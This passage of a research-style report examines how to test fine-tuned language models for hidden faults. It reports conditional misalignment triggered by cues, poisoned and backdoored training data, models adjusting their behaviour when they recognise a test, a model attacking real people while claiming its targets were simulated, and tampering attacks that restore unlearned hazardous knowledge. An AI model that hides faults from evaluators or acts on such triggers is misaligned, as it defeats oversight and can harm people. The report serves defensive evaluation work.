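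No published study appears to have measured whether tests that catch simple faults in a language model also catch complex ones. An experiment could start with eight simple faults in the retailer's model, such as the battery advice, the returns policy, a habit of agreeing with customers who are wrong, and weaker refusals about fraud. Researchers would train models with each fault alone, each pair and each set of three, using five matched random seeds for each.

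| Faults in the model | Number of versions | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| One | 8 | 40 |
| Two | 28 | 140 |
| Three | 56 | 280 |
| Total | 93 | 465 |

Each fault should involve the same number of bad examples whether it appears alone or in combination, and every dataset should be the same size. Otherwise, a combination might be easier to catch only because the model saw more bad data.

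For some pairs, the researchers could also train a separate LoRA adapter for each fault and add both to the original model, giving W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Combining the adapters requires no further training, so nothing else in the model changes. Comparing these models with ones trained on both faults at once would show how much of any interaction comes from the joint training.

The researchers would then draw many sets of, say, 50 prompts from a large pool and find the sets that catch all eight single faults. The main result would be the share of the 84 combinations that those sets also catch. To interpret it, they would need to compare those sets with others of the same size that cover the same subjects but miss some of the single faults. This matters because Just and colleagues found that tests covering code that earlier tests missed catch more faults of every kind.

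The rule for a kill must be the same for single faults and combinations. The sign-flip test on five matched pairs has a 1 in 32 chance of a false alarm, so a set of prompts would appear to kill two or three of the 84 combinations even if none of them had changed the model's behaviour.

Running the whole pool of prompts on every model would allow two more measurements. The researchers could calculate what share of the prompts that caught a fault on its own still caught it in combination with others, a share that Gopinath and colleagues estimated at 99.9%. They could also look for prompts that a model with several faults fails but models with only one of those faults pass. To test whether a two-valued judge makes masking more common, they could score the same answers twice, once as "refused" or "complied" and once on a finer scale.

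A high coupling rate in this experiment would establish coupling only among planted faults, which is the kind Offutt found. The researchers would also need real fine-tuning failures, which may be hard to collect. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding that only 3.48% of GitHub issues about deep-learning faults were reproducible. Large corruptions are easier to produce because researchers can train models on harmful data or plant backdoors themselves.

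For an evaluator deciding which faults to target, the most useful result would be how many of those large corruptions are caught by prompt sets that catch every small fault. If these sets caught 95% of the large corruptions, and comparable sets not tuned to small faults caught far fewer, the evaluator would have good reason to concentrate on small faults. If both kinds of set did equally well, the tuning would have added nothing against large corruptions.

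## Do ordinary test prompts reach faults that appear only in some contexts?

A set of prompts can catch a fault only if at least one of them makes the model misbehave. Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a prompt resembles the bad part of their training data, a fault called conditional misalignment (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). It works like a backdoor, except that the model learns the trigger from the data without anyone having to plant it.

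A severe fault that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue can look minor in testing. If the model gives vicious answers to prompts with the cue and good answers to all others, its average failure rate will be close to zero when few test prompts contain the cue, and exactly zero when none do.

### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write fish recipes that each included a poisonous ingredient, along with harmless recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Because only the fish recipes were poisonous, a model could fit the data by treating fish as a special case.

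For each of the eight general questions that Betley and colleagues had used to study emergent misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues wrote a version with a sea or fish theme. They sampled 100 answers to each version. These are three of the results for GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes:

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea-themed version |
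|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical figures to invite to a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers with any of the mixtures. The model in the table was also as accurate as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so a check for general damage would have missed the fault too. Yet the fault extended beyond recipes to a question about making money.

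### Insecure code among ordinary chat

The good and bad examples in the recipe experiment were very similar, but Dubiński and colleagues also mixed two completely different kinds of data, combining helpful answers to everyday requests with Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They trained at least three models on each mixture and asked them the eight general questions, none of which had anything to do with programming. They asked the questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

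| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When GPT-4o is trained on insecure code alone, about 20% of its answers to the ordinary questions are misaligned, so replacing a tenth of the code with everyday chat was enough to keep nearly all of the misalignment from showing up in the standard test. The chat may also have reduced the misalignment itself. Dubiński and colleagues mention a rate of 65% for GPT-4o trained only on insecure code when the prompts evoked programming, well above the 25.0% in the table, though the two rates may come from different prompts.

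More bad data didn't always make the fault easier to find. The average rate under the coding-style prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions, including one that asked what single wish the model would want the user to grant, the rate peaked at a middling share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%) to check that this wasn't chance. An evaluator who plants faults at several strengths to draw a sensitivity curve therefore can't assume that a question that exposes a weak fault will also expose a stronger one.

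These results weaken the argument that a safety evaluation should concentrate on small deviations because people would notice a gross failure without one. Bad examples that get into a real dataset by accident will usually be mixed with good ones, so an honest developer could train a model with a gross failure that ordinary use rarely reveals. Some misalignment appeared under the coding-style prompt even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The electronics retailer's 20 battery transcripts make up 0.4% of its data, and Dubiński and colleagues don't report results for a share that low.

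### Repairing the model with good data

A developer who discovers misalignment may try to remove it with further training. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained only on insecure code and trained them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, the retrained GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding-style prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

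So the extra training mostly repaired the model, but the standard test would miss the misalignment that remained. OpenAI's researchers had reported that 35 steps of training on secure code cut misalignment to 0.1%, but a low rate on general questions can't rule out a higher rate on prompts that contain a cue.

More of the fault may survive in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks and become more generally misaligned. After safety training on chat, the models no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests in which they carried out tasks as agents.

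### How many ordinary prompts it takes

Suppose a share c of test prompts contain the cue, and the model fails on a share r of those and on no others. Its overall failure rate is then c × r, and the usual sample-size formula gives the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The table uses GPT-4o's failure rates of 22.3% after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code and 0.41% after the 10,000 examples of good chat.

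| Share of prompts with the cue | Overall failure rate when r = 22.3% | Prompts needed when r = 22.3% | Prompts needed when r = 0.41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.3% | 12 | 730 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2% | 133 | about 7,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.22% | about 1,340 | about 73,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.022% | about 13,400 | about 730,000 |

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to more than a fifth of prompts that contain a certain cue, but only one prompt in 1,000 contains it. A test with 330 prompts then has a 93% chance of finding nothing wrong. An evaluator who knew the cue could expose the same fault with a dozen prompts containing it.

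The real numbers could be even higher, because the eight general questions give a model much more opportunity to say something malicious than a customer's question about a parcel does.

### Cues that are hard to guess

Python formatting seems an obvious cue to try only if the evaluator knows the model was trained on code, and other cues would be hard to guess even then. Earlier experiments had suggested that insecure code was harmless as training data if the user requested it for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that data and put the general questions inside a message from someone preparing materials for a class. The message also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when they asked the questions directly. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

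Dubiński and colleagues found stranger cues when they studied inoculation prompting, a technique that Anthropic has used in training Claude. The developer adds to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour in them, hoping that the model will behave well without the instruction. While training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, the researchers told it throughout that it was a malicious assistant. The resulting models did better on the ordinary questions, but became misaligned again when a system prompt told them to be truth-seeking or honest.

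Another test used a dataset containing 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, and added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Nine of the ten resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it, as long as the question also asked for the distinctive answer format used in those 90 examples. They often did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The results also varied a lot with the random seed. When the instruction was to be funny while role-playing, some models never gave the name and others gave it up to 90% of the time.

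A fault can appear mostly when a cue is present even if the training data contains no good examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models entirely on bad medical advice. Every request in the training data told the model to put its answer between two tags. When general questions included the same instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1.0% when they didn't. Models fine-tuned on risky financial advice still gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the instruction. Saxena suggests that ideas about money and risk are too widespread in a model's general knowledge for it to keep the bad advice separate.

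Saxena also found that an evaluator doesn't need the exact wording. Rephrasing the tag instruction lowered one model's rate from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%, which is still easy to detect. Another model had learned to begin its bad advice by saying that something looks like a duck. Telling it to say that something quacks like a duck worked at least as well. An evaluator with a roughly correct idea of the context may therefore find the fault, but still needs a source for that idea.

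Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting the company's models in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Letting the auditor read the training data

The training data is the most obvious place to look for a cue. Egler and colleagues tested how much access to this data helps by giving their auditing agent different sets of tools. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual training examples, ask for a summary of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models, and write and run code. It could also run the HEx-PHI benchmark of harmful requests, either as written or altered, for instance with a suspected trigger added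 to every request.

All eight attacks used training examples that would get past an ordinary content filter. Two used harmless examples to teach the model to stop refusing when it saw a certain system prompt, and two taught it to answer harmful requests in code. One hid a small amount of harmful data in a harmless dataset. Two trained the model on insecure programs, one of them with a trigger. The last trained it on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. Of the five benign models, two were trained on general collections of instructions and answers, one on material about proteins, one on text in Kashmiri, and one on the educational version of the insecure code.

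The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of attacked models in which the agent flagged the model, with the threshold set to allow a false positive rate of 1% or 5%.

| Tools | Flagged at 1% | Flagged at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI as written | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questioning the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
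| Reading examples, questioning, HEx-PHI as written | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Reading examples, questioning, altered HEx-PHI | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same three plus a summary of the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the standard benchmark alone detected 19.4% of attacks, while an agent with all the tools detected 56.2%. But each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so 1% means a single false alarm, and one or two unusually suspicious audits can move the threshold a long way. This is probably why an agent with everything except the ability to run code detected only 4.2%. The results at a 5% false positive rate are more stable. At that rate, every set of tools that combined the training data with some form of the benchmark detected 58% to 60% of attacks, about twice as many as the benchmark alone. The benefit of the training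 data is therefore much clearer than the benefit of any particular extra tool.

The training data helps the agent work out what to ask. In one audit, the agent read three training examples, learned the code they were written in, and sent the original and fine-tuned models an encoded question about making a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered the question. No list of questions in plain English would have revealed this. Reading a few examples is less useful when nearly all of them are harmless. The summary tool, which covers every example, let the agent find a small amount of harmful data in a larger dataset.

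Repeating the audit also caught more attacks. Egler and colleagues had another agent review the reports of ten separate audits, investigate further if necessary and give a final score. When the agents only inspected the training data and questioned the models, this method caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A provider would have to pay for more than ten times as much auditing.

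An attacker who expects an audit could write data to distract or mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own agent and failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### When mild damage counts as a false alarm

Many of the agent's false alarms had some basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Qi and colleagues had shown that ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals too. With better tools, the agent was more likely to find such damage, which raised the risk scores of some benign models as well as the attacked ones.

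Egler and colleagues classed the models by whether their fine-tuning was adversarial or benign, rather than by how safe they were afterwards. That suits a provider looking for hostile customers, because wrongly accusing an honest one is a serious mistake. But a provider that wants to stop any unsafe model would regard some alarms about benignly fine-tuned models as correct. If the agent discovered the retailer's battery fault, for example, the experiment's scoring would count this as a false positive. An evaluator therefore has to decide which faults to target before measuring false positives, because that decision determines which models count as sound.

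These labels can be uncertain, as with the model trained on educational insecure code. Egler and colleagues included it as benign because earlier work had found no emergent misalignment after such training. Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1 with the right cue, so an audit that flagged this model might have been right for a reason not yet known.

A skilled auditor can get an ordinary model to give a harmful answer, so one bad answer doesn't prove that fine-tuning damaged the model. Sending the same prompts to the original model several times would help separate faults introduced by fine-tuning from those the model already had.

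### Writing prompts to match the data

An evaluator doesn't need an AI agent to make use of the training data. Suppose 250 of the retailer's 5,000 transcripts came from an outside repair desk that gave reckless advice, and each of those 250 begins with a repair ticket number. The fine-tuned model might then give reckless advice on many subjects whenever a message begins with a ticket number. To check for faults like this, the retailer could sort its transcripts by source, format and subject, and write safety questions in the style of each group. It could also write a plain version of each question and put both versions to the fine-tuned model and the original. Comparing the answers would show whether the style or the fine-tuning was responsible.

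If the transcripts fell into 20 such groups, 12 questions per group would make 240 in total. If one group's style triggered a fault as often as the 22.3% seen in GPT-4o, that group's 12 questions would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. If the cue appeared in one prompt in 1,000, a random sample would need about 13,400 prompts for the same chance. Finding a fault that appeared only 0.41% of the time would take 730 questions per group, or 14,600 in total.

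The method works only if the evaluator sorts the data by the relevant feature. Sorting the recipes only by format would have put the poisonous ones in the same group as the rest. The method also can't reveal the cue for a fault inherited from the original model, because the retailer doesn't have that model's training data.

### Questions that bring out weak misalignment

An evaluator who doesn't have the training data can still ask more varied and more pointed questions. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They found that fine-tuned models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the eight general questions could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse.

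Pointed questions might provoke bad answers from any model, whatever its training data. To check this, Domingues and colleagues trained control models for 12 of their 13 datasets, using the same training prompts but good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the increase in the models trained on bad answers came from those answers, not from the test questions or fine-tuning in general.

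Domingues and colleagues left out test items on the same subject as the training data because they wanted to measure how far misalignment had spread. Those items are among the most likely to contain a cue, so a safety evaluator deciding whether to release a model should keep them and add more.

An evaluator could also search for questions that reveal faults by training some copies of the model to have a weak fault and matched copies without it. The evaluator would keep the questions from a large pool that best separate the two groups, then check them on faults that weren't used to select them. Questions with a fixed set of options or with serious consequences would be worth including in the pool, since a slightly misaligned model can give a harmless answer to a vague question.

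Some faults may be too weak for any practical number of questions to reveal. When only 5% of GPT-4o's training data was bad, OpenAI's researchers saw a change in its internal activations but no misaligned answers. An evaluator with access to the weights could look for such changes, but finding one wouldn't prove that the model will ever do harm.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its faults appear only outside tests, and adding more recognisable test prompts won't reveal them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

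A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure of whether it does, taken from Anthropic's own audits of the model. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge using evidence from the model's internals decided that recognising a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

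Other evidence on the effect is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behavior. But in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers told 20 models that their alignment was being tested, and this changed the models' judgments about war. For nine of them, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. Telling a model about a test is a stronger cue than the model's own suspicion, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary evaluation.

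Passing an evaluation is weaker evidence that a model is sound if faulty models can recognise the evaluation and behave well during it. Suppose 10% of models are faulty, and an evaluation normally catches 80% of those and never flags a sound one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being faulty. If half of the faulty models that would have been caught recognise the evaluation and behave well, that chance rises to about 6%. If all of them do, it stays at the original 10%, so the pass provides no information. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

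Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* examines a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack against real people who had no part in the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

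A model's ability to recognize tests is probably a smaller problem for the retailer than for a frontier laboratory, because that ability grows with model size and the retailer might fine-tune a fairly small model. If the retailer also keeps some of its thousands of real customer messages out of the training data and uses them as test prompts, the model will have little to help it tell the test from ordinary use.

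## Do results carry over to modified versions of the model?

The electronics retailer will have to keep updating its shop assistant as recalls and returns policies change. Every update produces a new model, and a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. Retesting costs money, so an evaluator may be tempted to reuse old results. To justify this, the evaluator might assume that a model which behaves well now will still do so after a small update, or that a model which withstands severe tampering will also withstand milder changes.

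### Alignment before and after an update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, who also ran the context-confusion experiments, examines what black-box tests can establish about a model that will be trained further. These tests use only prompts and answers, as most safety evaluations do.

Let f be a model and O a list of forbidden pairs (x, y), where y is an answer the model should never give to prompt x. The model is aligned now if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O.

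One step of training turns the weights θ into

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V).

Here V is the update data, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model fits that data. The gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and α is the step size. The model is robustly aligned with respect to V if it still gives no forbidden answer after this step, for every α ≥ 0. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so a model that fails this condition is unlikely to stay aligned through a full training run.

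Bakman and colleagues prove that a model can be aligned now without being robustly aligned, whatever O and V contain. They also prove that no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited prompts.

### Identical answers, different gradients

The proof concerns the end of a network, where two matrices, W₁ and W₂, multiply the input one after the other to give the output W₂W₁x. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, A⁻¹. Replace W₁ with AW₁, and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output is now

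(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

because A⁻¹ and A cancel. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no prompt can tell them apart. But the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix, so the same training step changes the two networks differently.

For example, suppose each matrix is a single number and two networks both output 1 when x is 1. The target output in the update data is 0.9. With the loss ½(output − 0.9)², a step of size 0.1 lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight.

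| | W₁ | W₂ | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First network, after | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Second network (A = 10), before | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second network, after | 9.999 | 0 | 0 |

The first network moves slightly towards the target, while the second goes far past it and outputs 0 for every input. With single numbers, A controls only how far the output moves. If W₁ passes at least two numbers to W₂, we can choose an A that makes the updated network give a particular forbidden output for a particular input. If it passes h numbers, one step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden outputs.

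An evaluator who could try every prompt would know whether the model is aligned now, but couldn't certify that it would stay aligned after one training step, even on a known and harmless dataset. This is because another network that gives exactly the same answers would become misaligned after the same step.

The theorem has a narrow scope. The proof uses squared loss and a single step that changes only the last two matrices. It also excludes some special cases, such as update data the network already fits perfectly. The theorem shows that fragile networks exist, but not how common they are.

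The theorem doesn't rule out useful testing after an update, because an evaluator can question the new version as thoroughly as the old one. It also doesn't cover an evaluator who can read the weights and would see that 10 and 0.1 differ from 1 and 1. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after the update.

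### Models built to fail after one step

To find out whether real language models could be this fragile, Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. These versions passed ordinary tests of safety, honesty and privacy. The researchers then trained each one for a single step on 32 harmless examples. The table shows the share of safe answers the Llama models gave to AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions.

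| Data used for the single step | Original model | Fragile version |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| General instructions the fragile version was designed for | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other examples from the same dataset | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| General instructions from another dataset | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics | 97.5% | 92.3% |

After the first of these updates, the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions also fell from 54.9% to 6.2%, and it revealed private information that it had withheld before. The mathematics update did little damage, so an evaluator who had tried only that one would have passed a model that almost any general instruction data could break.

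Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such fragility is common in ordinary training, though they think milder forms may arise naturally, such as misalignment after many harmless training steps. They also acknowledge that their fragile language models, unlike the networks in the proof, don't match a sound model on every prompt, so a thorough enough test might detect them. But they argue that whoever builds such a model can train it to behave well on any fixed benchmark.

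This is mainly a reason for the retailer to be careful about where it gets its original model. If it downloaded a stranger's model and tested it only before fine-tuning, the test could miss a fault that the fine-tuning would activate. Testing the finished assistant would give the retailer a chance to find the fault.

### Ordinary updates

The original Llama hardly changed after one step, but a normal fine-tuning run takes many more steps, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The effect of a particular update is hard to predict. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medically fine-tuned models with general-purpose counterparts. The medical model had a lower rate of safety violations in seven of the 14 pairs, no more than chance would predict. The UltraMedical models were consistently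 safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-related measure in the study. Neither study supports relying on medical training to make a model more careful with patients.

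Updates can also weaken the filters around a model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines guard models, which check other models' inputs or outputs for harmful content. Fine-tuning these models on harmless instructions raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%. The increase was 13.0 percentage points on one benchmark but only 3.2 on another.

This kind of damage arises in the tuned model rather than the published original, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing it. The developer who fine-tuned the model is therefore usually in the best position to look for the damage.

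### What a tampering test predicts

The argument that severe tests cover mild changes has a precedent in engineering. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) cites the principle that engineers should test a safety-critical system under stresses at least as extreme as those it will face in use. It proposes stress-testing language models by altering their weights or internal activations.

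Che and colleagues ran most of their experiments on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case about dangerous biology. They tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five attacks used prompts, and six tampered with the model, including by fine-tuning it on harmless data, fine-tuning it on biology texts and removing some of its weights.

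The tampering revealed knowledge that the prompts had not. One unlearning method, for example, cut a model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, about the score expected from guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

For 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology texts recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to cautiously estimate what an unknown prompt attack might achieve, although the estimate would sometimes be too low.

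A cautious estimate of the worst case doesn't necessarily show which models are more vulnerable than others. Harmless fine-tuning and removing weights showed this better, because their results correlated with those of the prompt attacks, including the institute's. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by which models they worked on, harmless fine-tuning was in a group with some of the prompt attacks, while fine-tuning on biology texts was separate. So even in this experiment, fine-tuning on biology texts was not just a more severe test of the same weakness that harmless fine-tuning measured.

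Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. But success at recovering answers to one set of biology questions only weakly predicted how models did on the institute's separate biology evaluation.

All 65 models came from the same original, and most were checkpoints from eight training runs, so they provide less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Che and colleagues also tested whether nine models would answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than the prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to establish whether the two kinds of result were correlated.

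### Harmful and harmless tampering compared

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had built-in defences against attacks. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were harmless fine-tuning on text from books, with and without a LoRA adapter. Six were harmful fine-tuning, including one version in French and three that taught the model to comply with requests phrased in a certain way. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

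They scored answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing the answer was. For nearly every combination of model and method, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, they would have counted some models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability to help.

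Every model reached a score of at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence, average scores after malicious tampering were between 0.82 and 0.85. As with Zhang and colleagues' three models, these scores are too similar to show which model would hold up best under ordinary use.

The CRL defence changes how a model represents harmful prompts internally. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average score of 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious tampering, it averaged 0.85 in both cases. A developer who looked only at the malicious results would have concluded that the defence was useless, even though it may be useful to honest customers.

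Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks without badly damaging the model. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, came closest. A version released by TAR's developers lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Che and colleagues' TAR models likewise resisted most attempts to recover knowledge but struggled to write fluently.

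Some defences did better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong attack, all three models scored at least 0.82 with either of the two defences they adjusted. A model that fails a severe test may therefore still pass a mild one.

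An evaluator would like to infer that a model that passes a severe test would also pass a mild one. These results can't confirm that, because no model passed the severe test with its abilities intact. Hossain and colleagues report correlations between different ways of scoring harm or ability, but they don't report whether the models that did best after harmful fine-tuning also did best after harmless fine-tuning.

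### When a severe test covers a mild change

A model that stays safe after a large fine-tuning change may still become unsafe after a smaller one, because two datasets can move its weights in different directions. Fine-tuning changes don't fall on a single scale as loads on a beam do, where a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold one. The coupling effect doesn't solve this problem, since it is a claim about combining simple faults.

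A severe test covers a mild change if the evaluator has shown that harm stays below a limit for every change in a set that includes the mild one. Suppose a developer could show that no fine-tuning run of up to 1,000 steps, on any data, raises the harmful-answer rate above 2%. That result would cover an honest customer's 200-step run. But testing nine attacks gives results for only those nine, which don't include the customer's run.

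The test must also measure the harm that the mild change could cause. If an attack fails to make the retailer's model explain how to build a weapon, that is some evidence that customer-service transcripts won't either, because they encourage it much less, but it is no evidence about the advice on swollen batteries.

Even refusals could survive an attack but weaken under ordinary fine-tuning. A defence might work by making it hard for the model to learn from harmful text. The retailer's transcripts contain no harmful text, so that defence might do nothing while thousands of helpful replies taught the model to answer whatever customers asked. None of these studies found a model that resisted attacks but weakened in this way, but an evaluator can check for it with little extra work by also fine-tuning the model on a few harmless datasets.

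### Retesting every version or sampling likely updates

An evaluator can test each new version of the model before release. Alternatively, the evaluator can fine-tune copies of the model on a sample of realistic datasets and test the copies to estimate how the model will respond to the kinds of update it is likely to receive.

If one evaluation costs e and one fine-tuning run costs t, retesting u updates costs u × e, since the developer would have trained those versions anyway. Testing k sample updates costs k × (t + e). Finding no unsafe model in a random sample of 300 updates would again put the failure rate below about 1%, provided the evaluation catches every unsafe model. The table gives the costs as multiples of e, assuming t = e.

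| | Retailer with 12 updates a year | Hosting service with 10,000 customer models |
|---|---|---|
| Retest every version | 12 | 10,000 |
| Test 300 sample updates | 600 | 600 |

The retailer should retest, which is 50 times cheaper than sampling and gives a result for the model that customers will use. For the hosting service, sampling costs only 6% as much as retesting. But a failure rate just under 1% could mean nearly 100 unsafe models, and the service wouldn't know which they were. Sampling can help it choose which original models to offer, but each customer's model still needs its own test.

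The sample also has to resemble the real updates. Bakman and colleagues' fragile Llama held up after an update on mathematics but failed after one on general instructions. A hostile customer can also choose data unlike anything in the sample. The developer of an open model has to rely on samples, which should include both harmless and malicious fine-tuning. The malicious fine-tuning can take little compute if it only aims to restore something that training has suppressed. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks needed up to 16 training steps, whereas one of their prompt attacks ran the model at least 5,120 times.

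Even a modest evaluation can take a lot of work to repeat. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* argues that a reliable estimate requires several rounds of both fine-tuning and testing, under the various settings that users can choose. A developer that updates its model every week could run a short test each time and a full one every quarter. If the short test used 200 prompts and the full test 1,840, this would take 17,760 prompts a year, compared with 95,680 for running the full test every week. Each short test would have about a 13% chance of missing a new fault that affected 1% of prompts.

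*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of prompts, which makes versions comparable, and on a fresh set that differs from it. It also proposes a simple measure of change between version t and version t + 1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where g(x) is the type of outcome for prompt x, such as answering or refusing. Suppose that, out of 500 harmful requests, a new version answers 8 that the old one refused and refuses 7 that the old one answered. The share answered rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but D is 15/500, or 3%, and the evaluator has 15 prompts to examine. The evaluator should also run the old version twice to see how much of D is chance.

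*RADE* warns that D can't detect a change in the content of an answer. If an update brought back the old battery advice, the model would answer the customer both before and after the update, so D would be zero. The retailer would also need to check whether the answers were correct.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline in safety. If the retailer allowed the harmful-answer rate to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points per update, twelve monthly rises of 0.4 points would all pass, and the rate would end the year 4.8 points higher. Also comparing each version with the first approved one would reveal the total increase.

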